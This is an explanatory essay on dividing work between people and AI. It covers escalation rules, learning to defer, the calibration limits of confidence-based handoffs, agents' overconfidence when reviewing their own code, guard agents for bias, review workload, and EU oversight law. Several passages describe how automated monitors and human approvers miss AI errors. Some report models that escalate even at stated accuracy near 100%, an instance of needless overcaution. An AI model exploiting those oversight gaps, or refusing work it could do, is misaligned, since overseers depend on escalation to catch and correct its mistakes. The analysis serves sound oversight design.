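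In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of planted targets in the laboratory. Students looked for a letter T or O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10% of the displays. In one experiment with 32 students, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

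The planted targets helped students find only targets of the same kind. In another experiment, when every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that students looked sooner at shapes resembling the targets they had seen most often but didn't examine more of each display, which may explain the result. A company that planted only dangerous deletions might therefore make its approvers better at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords.

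In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test for users of AI, which involves slipping mistakes into AI advice to see whether people such as doctors notice them. For an agent, the software could show a fake request and discard the answer, as Anthropic's experiment did. Anthropic planted only one per session, so nobody has tested whether approvers who see fake requests regularly would catch more of them.

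A gain of about eight percentage points, as in the laboratory, would still leave people far worse than the classifier at spotting obviously dangerous commands. Planting one fake for every three real requests would also give them a third more to read. Planted faults would be more useful where the classifier misjudges consent. A company could mix requests that go slightly beyond what the user asked for with unusual but legitimate ones, and see whether its approvers can tell them apart.

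## How tasks are divided between people and AI

A company can divide checking in advance, as engineers first did, by assigning some kinds of task to people and the rest to software. It can also divide checking case by case, with software handling most cases and passing the rest to a person. The third premise, that the pipeline can identify which cases need a person, matters most when checking is divided case by case.

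### Fixed lists and levels of automation

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. It said people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, generalising from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, repetitive work, calculation, deduction and doing many things at once. Designers could use the list to give each task to whichever did it better.

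Parts of the list still hold, such as machines' advantage at repetitive work, which Anthropic's permission experiment illustrated. But language models now recognise patterns, improvise and recall facts well enough to cast doubt on several of the advantages the list gives to humans, and a new list might be outdated when the next model is released.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer division of work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, on a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting without human input. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. A hiring agent might gather applications at level 10 but send rejections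 at level 5. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to consider the effects on the person first, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a newer six-level scale for AI agents. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. A level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in that study sent emails, ran commands and managed files, but appeared to be at level 2.

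Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 to the idea of deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. They argued that automating a task changes the work that remains, and that people adapt their skills and routines to it. A recruiter who reads all 10,000 applications knows what an ordinary one looks like. If software handles the 9,800 easy ones, the recruiter sees only the 200 unusual ones and has less sense of what is normal. An error rate measured before the task was automated may not apply afterward.

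This is a good reason to test people on the tasks that automation leaves to them, but dividing work can still help. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains where people and AI divided the work.

Vakali and Dimitriadis promise a division like Fitts's, in which people do the tasks they do more efficiently than AI. They cite *Symphony*, a 2022 paper by Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues, for the method. The paper presents software for building interactive displays of data and models for use in programming notebooks or on web pages. Teams at Apple who tried the software on their own projects found duplicate records, labelling errors and types of cases that their models handled badly. Such displays could help a validator notice faults that no automated check was designed to find. But none of the paper's stated contributions is a method for deciding which tasks people should do, so FAIRTOPIA still lacks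 one.

### When a case is worth escalating

Escalation needs no fixed list, because two cases of the same kind can go different ways. Passing a case to a person pays when the expected loss it avoids exceeds the cost of review:

(machine's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of a mistake > cost of review

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000 and a review costs 5. If the machine is wrong on 2% of such cases and the person on 1%, a review avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so it is worth the cost. If the machine's error rate is 1.2%, a review avoids an expected loss of only 2, so the company should let the machine decide, even though the person is still more accurate.

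Some escalation rules leave out the person's errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that, if reviewers make no mistakes, a machine should escalate when its chance of being right is below this threshold:

threshold = 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of a mistake)

With the costs above, the threshold is 99.5%, so a machine that is right 98.8% of the time would escalate. An unreviewed decision has an expected cost of 12, while a review costs 5 if the reviewer is never wrong. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time, the expected cost of escalating is 5 + 10 = 15, which is more than leaving the decision unreviewed. The simpler rule, which ignores reviewer error, suits the study because the study defines the right answer as whatever the person prefers, but it doesn't suit a pipeline whose recruiters also make mistakes.

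The difference between two error rates doesn't show how many mistakes a reviewer corrects and how many they introduce. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026), which deals with passing questions from a small model to a large one, separates rescues, where the second party corrects a mistake, from harms, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In 1,000 cases, a recruiter might correct 18 of the machine's 20 mistakes and introduce 8 new ones, which would lower the error rate from 2% to 1%. Escalating only the 18 cases the recruiter would correct would lower it to 0.2%. However, if the machine and the recruiter fail on the same hard cases, a rule that escalates the hardest cases sends the recruiter the ones where review helps least.

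The burden of review also varies. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several agents send questions to one person, so a question from one agent delays the answer to another. Some questions don't need a person. For example, a procurement agent might find a missing specification in the records of earlier orders. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for reviewers' limited time by capping the share of documents they review or the hours they work. Its formula also includes the losses that remain after review. The paper is theoretical, but its list of what to measure is useful, and includes how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change work that was right.

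### Learning to defer

The escalation rule needs error rates for each case rather than averages. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to estimate whether it or a person would do better on each case, which they called learning to defer. Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty each time it declined to answer, which Madras and colleagues show amounts to assuming the person is equally good at every case. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer. A fixed penalty would train it to pass these cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at detecting them.

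Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as making this quantity as small as possible:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1(r(x) = 0) + ℓₑ(x, y, m) × 1(r(x) = 1) ]

- x is what the model can see about the case, and y is the right answer.
- h(x) is the model's answer, and m is the person's.
- r(x) is the decision to defer: 0 keeps the case and 1 passes it to the person.
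- ℓ is the cost of using the model's answer. ℓₑ is the cost of using the person's, which can include the cost of the review.
- 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each case incurs only one of the two costs.
- E is the average over all cases.

If all mistakes are equally serious and human review carries no penalty, the best policy defers to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the model. Because L is hard to minimise directly, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and prove that their substitute for L has the same best policy.

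They also explain why the model should learn to answer and to defer at the same time. Suppose a simple model can learn to judge either engineers or sales staff well, but not both, and the company's recruiters are excellent at judging engineers. A model trained without the deferral rule would be fitted to both groups and judge both poorly. One trained together with the rule can specialise in sales staff and leave the engineers to the recruiters.

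Madras and colleagues tested their method on real records, including data on whether defendants reoffended, but with simulated decision-makers. In one test, they flipped 30% of the simulated decision-maker's answers about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to defer less often on those defendants, and the best combinations of the two outperformed either alone. But a simulated decision-maker doesn't get tired, or change its habits when the mix of cases changes, so the test doesn't address the problem that Dekker and Woods raised.

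### Why two good confidence scores are not enough

Learning to defer requires records of what people decided on the same cases as the model. Dividing tasks by confidence alone would be easier, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this can go wrong even if the model's and the person's confidence exactly match their reliability.

Suppose a model and a recruiter each estimate the chance that an applicant is suitable:

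| Applicants | Model's estimate | Recruiter's estimate | Actually suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Both sets of estimates are calibrated, meaning they match the real frequencies. Of the 100 applicants the model rates at 90%, 90 are suitable, and of the 50 it rates at 40%, 20 are. The same goes for the recruiter. If the model and the recruiter each accept the applicants they rate above 50%, each judges 120 of the 150 correctly.

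Now suppose the model decides the cases where its confidence is 90% and sends the recruiter the other 50, which it rates as unsuitable with only 60% confidence. The recruiter judges 20 of those 50 correctly, whereas the model would have judged 30 correctly. The pipeline judges 110 applicants correctly in total, fewer than either the recruiter or the model would alone.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two or more such estimates into a yes or no. Any rule that never does worse than the least accurate party must essentially always follow the same party. The exception is when a calibrated reviewer gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because following them is then safe whatever the machine estimates. This supports letting the machine decide and having a person override only obvious mistakes, though real people are sometimes certain and wrong.

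Peng and colleagues prove only that confidence alone cannot guarantee a good result. A rule may still work well on a company's own cases, but the company needs records of both sets of estimates and the outcomes to find out. In the example, those records would show that applicants on whom the model and recruiter disagree are never suitable. Rejecting all 20 of them would raise the number of correct decisions to 130.

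### Do models and agents know when to ask?

Real models are often not calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict outcomes such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then to choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. They usually told the model how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, to separate caution from self-knowledge.

The models differed widely in how often they escalated at the same stated accuracy. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano was equally likely to do either at about 91%. On the fitted trend, two other models would escalate more than half the time even at 100%. A company that replaced one model with another from the same family could therefore greatly change its reviewers' workload, even if its escalation policy stayed the same.

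The researchers also estimated the accuracy each model assumed for itself when they gave it no figure. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages were misleading here too. GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan case to 27 points too high on one type of online comment.

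Training fixed part of the problem. A small Qwen model learned to compare the expected costs of a mistake and a review. When the prompt gave the model's accuracy, it chose correctly whether to escalate almost every time, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. Without that figure, the model could not reliably estimate its own accuracy and made up a number, usually between 75% and 85%. It then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake cost four times as much as a review.

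Agents also have difficulty noticing that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled several pieces of information in each. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask questions, and a language model acting as a colleague answered any that identified a gap.

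| Agent's model | Database tasks solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps, and none solved more than 10% of the tasks. The agents would probably solve a larger share in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that nobody could guess and that would each ruin the result. The share of gaps they asked about is a fairer measure. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

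Having the agent ask all its questions at the start would not have helped much. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, because many were visible only in the data. Similarly, a person who approves a hiring agent's plan may not be asked about part-time jobs if the agent hasn't yet opened the job histories.

A better first judge makes escalation far more efficient. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast decision models that escalate doubtful items to a stronger model, Claude Opus. On one benchmark, a weak model had to escalate 80% of items to come within a point of Opus's accuracy, while a better one had to escalate only 10%. On another benchmark, the better model escalated 60% and still fell two points short. More labelled examples also helped in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), where a cautious rule typically escalated 32% of cases when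 96 labels were used to choose the confidence threshold, and 13% when 384 were used. Both studies tested how well models select cases to escalate, but they escalated to another model, so they don't show what people would do with those cases.

### Faults that never reach a person

All of these methods depend on the machine showing some sign of doubt. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the automated check flagged 135 and caught 40 of the 50 faults. If a person reviews only what it flags, they never see the other 10 faults, so their added recall is zero, however skilled they are. They can only dismiss false alarms, and if they also dismiss some real faults, recall falls:

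recall of the pipeline = recall of the check × recall of the reviewer on what it flags

If the automated check flags 80% of faults and a reviewer recognises 60% of those, the pipeline catches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all faults. The company would catch 80% by rejecting everything the check flagged. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) similarly notes that when a fast screening model passes doubtful work to a slower one, errors that the first model misses never reach the second review.

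Escalating by confidence has the same weakness when agents are confident in their mistakes, as they often are. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 programming tasks, and another copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated its chance of being correct. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of the solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

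A pipeline that accepted every solution with an estimate of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failures without human review. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the estimates for good and bad solutions overlapped almost completely. The tasks were hard for those models, and newer models fail less often, but their estimates for the remaining failures may be just as high.

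### Random audits, second checks and stakes

One option is to have people review a random sample of the work that passed the automated checks. The sample can include faults that look normal to the machine, but reviewers have to read a lot to find them. If a silent defect affects 1% of applications, the company has to audit about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, which takes 30 hours at six minutes each. If the reviewer recognises such a defect only 60% of the time, they need about 500 applications and 50 hours. For a defect that affects one application in 1,000, these sample sizes and times are about ten times as high.

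Audits are therefore poor at catching isolated mistakes but good at exposing faults that affect many people. If the hiring model ignores part-time jobs and a fifth of applicants have had one, a sample of 20 will probably include several of them. Once a reviewer spots the problem, the company can fix it for everyone. Audits also supply the records needed for learning to defer. If a company keeps only its reviewers' decisions on escalated cases, it can't tell how they would have done on cases where the machine was confident.

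Adding a second automated check costs less than adding people. Kaddour and colleagues asked some of the reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of judging whether the solution was correct. The share of failed solutions that were given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost of each review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, an ordinary review gave an incomplete fix an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting review found what was missing and gave the fix a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction to look for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions alike, so it didn't help the agent tell them apart.

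Adding a second check helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) uses disagreement between models to decide when to call in a person, but warns that models are often wrong together. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before work began, whether an attempt would succeed, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting instructions, agreement fell to 44%. A pipeline that escalated every disagreement would then have sent more than half of the work to people, and most of the shared predictions would still have been wrong. Pairing fixed rules with an LLM judge is more promising, because the two missed different faults in Ghafouri's hospital simulation.

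A second check can also require much more human work to catch additional errors. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), combining Claude Opus with other methods raised the share of errors sent for review from 69% to 87%, but reduced the share of cases decided automatically from 51% to 21%. If Opus alone and the combination would have made the same errors, adding randomly chosen cases to Opus's own escalations until people reviewed the same 79% of cases would also have sent about 87% of errors for review. Comparisons of escalation methods should therefore include random selection at the same workload.

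The remaining option is to escalate by stakes and ignore confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* applies this rule to irreversible or costly actions, so a person sees the 400 rejection emails before they go out, even if the agent is fully confident in them. The rule follows from the original escalation formula. If a mistake costs 100,000 and a review costs 5, a review is worth its cost as long as the person's error rate is at least 0.005 percentage points lower than the agent's, so even a small doubt about the agent's confidence is enough to justify it.

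Escalating by stakes requires as much review and delay however reliable the agent becomes, because even an agent that is never wrong has to wait for approval. It also misses harm that builds up from small decisions. Rejecting every applicant with a career break could exclude hundreds of women, even though each wrong rejection may do the company little harm. Escalation also depends on the person being attentive when the request comes, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly weren't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing people's verdicts with the automated monitor's separately for each level of risk, and giving the people who handle rare failures regular practice.

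### Whose cases reach a person

Escalation can also treat groups of people differently. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that answer only when they are confident. On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models declined more cases, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or even fell.

In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only the half of cases where it was most confident. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, the model was less accurate on the worst group when it was more confident.

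This happened because the models had learned shortcuts. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear a patient who has fluid but no tube, and who may still be waiting for treatment. Such confident mistakes were disproportionately common in the groups where the models performed worst, and a rule that escalates only uncertain cases doesn't send them to a human reviewer.

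Something similar could happen in hiring. Suppose 900 applicants come from a large group and 100 from a small one, and the model misjudges 90 applicants from the large group and 20 from the small one. The company sends 200 low-confidence cases to its recruiters, who decide all of them correctly. Most of the model's mistakes about the large group have low confidence scores, so the recruiters correct 72 of them, but they correct only 2 of the mistakes about the small group.

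| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without escalation | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate with escalation | 2% | 18% |

The pipeline now makes 36 mistakes instead of 110, and no group is worse off. But members of the small group have gone from being twice as likely as others to suffer a mistake to nine times as likely.

Human reviewers can narrow or widen such a gap. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases the models kept. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that escalation creates two tracks, in which some people get a decision made with AI and others get one made by a person alone. If reviewers are prejudiced against a group whose cases are often escalated, escalation exposes that group to the prejudice. In simulation, Madras and colleagues' system could respond by deferring at different rates for different groups. An employer who openly set different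 rates might have to justify them in court.

Escalation rates can be similar across some groups and differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will answer questions. When the models declined to make a fifth of the predictions overall, the share was 19–22% for every gender category, but it rose with age, from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. Even groups with the same escalation rate can differ in accuracy, because the models can make more confident mistakes for one group than for another.

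Jones and colleagues had some success with a remedy that comes before escalation, which is to train models to be about equally accurate for every group. Declining doubtful cases then improved accuracy for all groups. The training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and companies don't always have that information.

### Guard agents that call in a recruiter

Pesare, Dolci and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, propose a pipeline designed to call in a person when it detects unfairness. This is the step missing from FAIRTOPIA's algorithm. Their design has three phases:

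1. *Plan.* The agent proposes a series of actions without carrying any of them out.
2. *Review.* A coordinating program reads the plan and switches on "guard agents" suited to its risks. Each guard looks for one kind of bias, such as bias by gender or religion, and tries to correct it. If it cannot, it passes the plan to a person, who has the final decision.
3. *Execute.* The agent carries out the plan.

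The paper illustrates the design with a recruiter who asks for a ranking of two software engineers. The system ranks the man first, although the woman has more relevant experience. The coordinator identifies ranking applicants as a sensitive task and switches on the gender guard, which finds that gender may have affected the order. The recruiter then reviews both candidates and chooses the woman.

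This is a scenario, not an experiment, so everyone in it does the right thing. Unlike participants in the US hiring experiment, the recruiter gets a warning about what to look for and has a clearly better candidate to choose. But the recruiter gets involved only if the coordinator switches on the right guard and the guard detects the bias. If each of those steps worked 90% of the time, and the recruiter chose correctly 90% of the time, the pipeline would correct about 73% of biased rankings.

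Indirect bias would be the hardest kind for the guard to detect. If the guard reran the ranking with the candidates' genders swapped, as Barach's audit does, it could miss a penalty for career breaks, and then it would not call in a human reviewer.

The coordinator can also make a mistake earlier, when it decides whether to turn the guards on. Pesare and colleagues consider fairness less relevant to descriptive tasks, such as writing reports about employees, and would leave the guards off for these to save effort. But a report that calls one employee "supportive" and another "a natural leader" could influence who gets promoted. The company would notice this only if someone also read a sample of the reports the guards hadn't checked.

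## Whether human review reduces automation

A company that adds human review to a fully automated pipeline always adds human time. A company whose staff used to do the work by hand can add a lot of review and still save most of their time. The fourth premise, that few enough cases need people for the work to stay automated, is therefore easiest to test against the time people used to spend. "Automated" can also refer to three different things:

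- the share of cases that no person touches;
- the human time that each finished result takes;
- who makes the decision.

Vakali and Dimitriadis promise that involving people "will not reduce automation", but they don't specify which sense of automation they mean. A process can remain automated in one sense but not in another, as four ways of handling the 10,000 job applications show.

| Arrangement | Applications nobody reads | Recruiters' time | Who decides |
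|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters spend 6 minutes on each application | 0% | 1,000 hours | Recruiters |
| Recruiters spend 2 minutes on each, using the agent's summary | 0% | 333 hours | Recruiters, if the summary is fair |
| Recruiters spend 30 seconds confirming each recommendation | 0% | 83 hours | Mostly the model |
| The model decides 95%, and a panel spends 2 hours of staff time on each of the rest | 95% | 1,000 hours | Mostly the model |

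In the last arrangement, people read only 5% of the applications, but the company saves no time. With 30-second confirmations, a person checks every application and the company cuts the time spent by 92%, though its recruiters are probably no longer making the decisions.

### The arithmetic of review time

Suppose a job used to take a person 60 minutes. An agent now does it, and the person only reviews the results. The most that one person's output can be multiplied by is:

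maximum multiple = time the job used to take ÷ (share of results reviewed × time per review)

If a task used to take a person 60 minutes and each of the agent's results needs a 5-minute review, that person can deliver at most 60 ÷ 5 = 12 times as much as before. With 20-minute reviews, the limit is 3 times. If only one result in ten gets a 20-minute review, the average is 2 minutes per result and the limit is 30 times. A faster agent cannot raise these limits, because they depend only on how long the task and the review take a person.

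Real gains are smaller because people also write instructions and redo faulty work. Suppose the instructions take 5 minutes, one result in ten is faulty, and redoing a faulty result takes the full hour. If a person spends 20 minutes reviewing each result, the average result takes 5 + 20 + 6 = 31 minutes of human time, so output roughly doubles. If they review only one result in ten, the average falls to 5 + 2 + 0.6 = 7.6 minutes and output rises almost eightfold, but nine in ten of the faulty results go out unread.

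Review takes up a growing share of the process as agents get faster. If an agent works for 40 minutes and then waits 20 minutes for a review before starting its next job, it delivers one result an hour and is idle a third of the time. An agent ten times as fast delivers 2.5 results an hour and is idle 83% of the time. Running several agents at once can raise the total only to three an hour, because the reviewer then has no time left. If the agents produce four an hour, the backlog grows by eight results in an eight-hour day. The reviewer can keep up by cutting each review to 15 minutes, and may do so without anyone deciding that 15 minutes is enough.

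### One radiologist or two

Breast screening in Sweden shows that people can look at every case and still do much less work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI-supported process worked as follows:

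1. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also display marks on suspicious areas, and had instructions to do so only at the end of their own reading.
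4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They were told to recall those in the top 1% for risk unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

| | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

In a trial of breast cancer screening with AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the same reduction in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. In the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5%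 of women without cancer. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

By the first measure, the trial automated nothing, because a radiologist read essentially every examination. Radiologists also kept the final decision, though the instruction about the top 1% gave the AI some influence over it. The only saving was in human time per result. Hernström and colleagues measured it in readings, so the saving in minutes could be larger or smaller.

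This approach can't reduce the number of readings much further. The average examination took 2.07 readings without AI and 1.15 with it. If every examination needs at least one, the reduction can't exceed 52%. A larger reduction would require letting the AI clear some women by itself. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some support for that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were within the margin the researchers had set in advance for being no worse than two radiologists.

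Whether AI saves work depends on where in the process it is used. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. This outperformed ordinary double reading, but it saved no readings and sent extra examinations to a meeting of radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 33.5% in Denmark's national programme.

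Savings like those in the Swedish trial aren't guaranteed in an agent pipeline. The trial's risk score was accurate enough to show where a second reader would be most useful, whereas the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave similar estimates for good and bad solutions. In the trial, one radiologist also still read each low-scoring examination and could find a cancer that the AI had missed.

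### Fewer interruptions for programmers

With Claude Code's auto mode, people no longer approve each action. Auto mode blocks more dangerous commands than people did, and it may also raise output. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). However, it doesn't describe adjusting for who chose auto mode, and keener or more productive programmers may have adopted it sooner.

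If auto mode caused the whole 25% increase and nothing else changed, answering permission requests had been taking about a fifth of the time behind each pull request (1 − 1/1.25 = 20%). Interruptions fell by much more than that. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The two figures cover different groups of users, but they suggest that most of the time behind each pull request went on something other than permission requests.

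People spend some of that time reviewing finished work, which auto mode does not replace. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. Before auto mode existed, he built a prototype that approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He still checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. He now focuses on finished work and anything that affects other people, rather than on individual actions.

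Independent data suggest that reviewers are struggling to keep up. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer. If one team's averages rose by both amounts, it would have nearly four times as many pull requests in review at once (1.98 × 1.91 ≈ 3.8). The data show only an association, and they predate today's agents, which produce far more code.

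### Anthropic's own workforce

Anthropic's staff use agents more heavily than almost anyone, so their experience may show what heavier use leads to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents in employees' interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and concluded that human attention now limits what agents can deliver. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person.

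Idle agents aren't necessarily a problem. In the earlier example, the faster agent was idle 83% of the time and still delivered two and a half times as much. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A harder problem is that agents are bad at conveying which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

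The share of sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work", or managing agents, rose from 10% to 22% in half a year, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Reviewing was only part of this meta-work. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, an automated classifier read 2,000 one-line descriptions of chats and also counted planning for other agents, writing reusable instructions and building dashboards. The share of sessions may also differ from the share of working time.

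Employees in some departments don't have time to read everything their agents write. Hochstein reports that reading a week's output at 250 words a minute would take 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it. Much of this text is probably working notes that nobody needs to read, but someone still has to decide which parts matter.

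Despite this, human time per result seems to have fallen sharply. Engineers now make about five times as many commits (saved code changes) as in December 2025. If their hours and the size of a commit stayed the same, each commit takes about 80% less human time. According to the Korean summary, programmers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than handwritten code. That is reassuring about faults people notice, but programmers won't remove code because of a defect they haven't found. Anthropic tripled in size within a year and hasn't published the underlying data, so outsiders can't check how much of the change is due to AI.

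By these figures, checking can take up a larger share of people's jobs even though each result takes less of their time. A company that looked only at how busy its reviewers were might wrongly conclude that automation had failed.

### When a person's involvement counts in law

Who makes the decision is partly a legal question. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

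A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person merely approves it as a formality. Europe's data protection authorities, in guidelines revised in 2018, call for meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their role was much more than symbolic.

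Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about them. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. It reasoned that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the bank usually can't explain how SCHUFA calculated the score. By the same logic, a firm that sells hiring scores could be making decisions under Article 22 even if a recruiter at another company clicks "reject".

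The judgment doesn't specify how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Agreement alone would be a poor test, since a careful recruiter would also agree with a good model most of the time. How long recruiters spend, what they look at besides the score and whether they can overrule it are better evidence of their role.

If recruiters confirmed each recommendation in 30 seconds, the hiring company would save over 900 hours but would struggle to show that their review was meaningful. Spending six minutes on each application would be much easier to defend, but it would save no time.

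The 2018 guidelines suggest an alternative for companies that receive tens of thousands of applications and may need full automation to draw up a shortlist. Such a company could rely on the contract exception and offer human review on request. If the model rejects 8,000 people and 3% of them ask for a half-hour review, the company spends 120 hours on reviews. However, this helps only applicants who suspect a mistake, and an applicant may not know that the model marked them down for a career break.

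### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them. It doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. A company might comply by auditing samples and intervening when something goes wrong, while most applications go through without human review. But complying with Article 14 wouldn't exempt the company from Article 22 of the GDPR.

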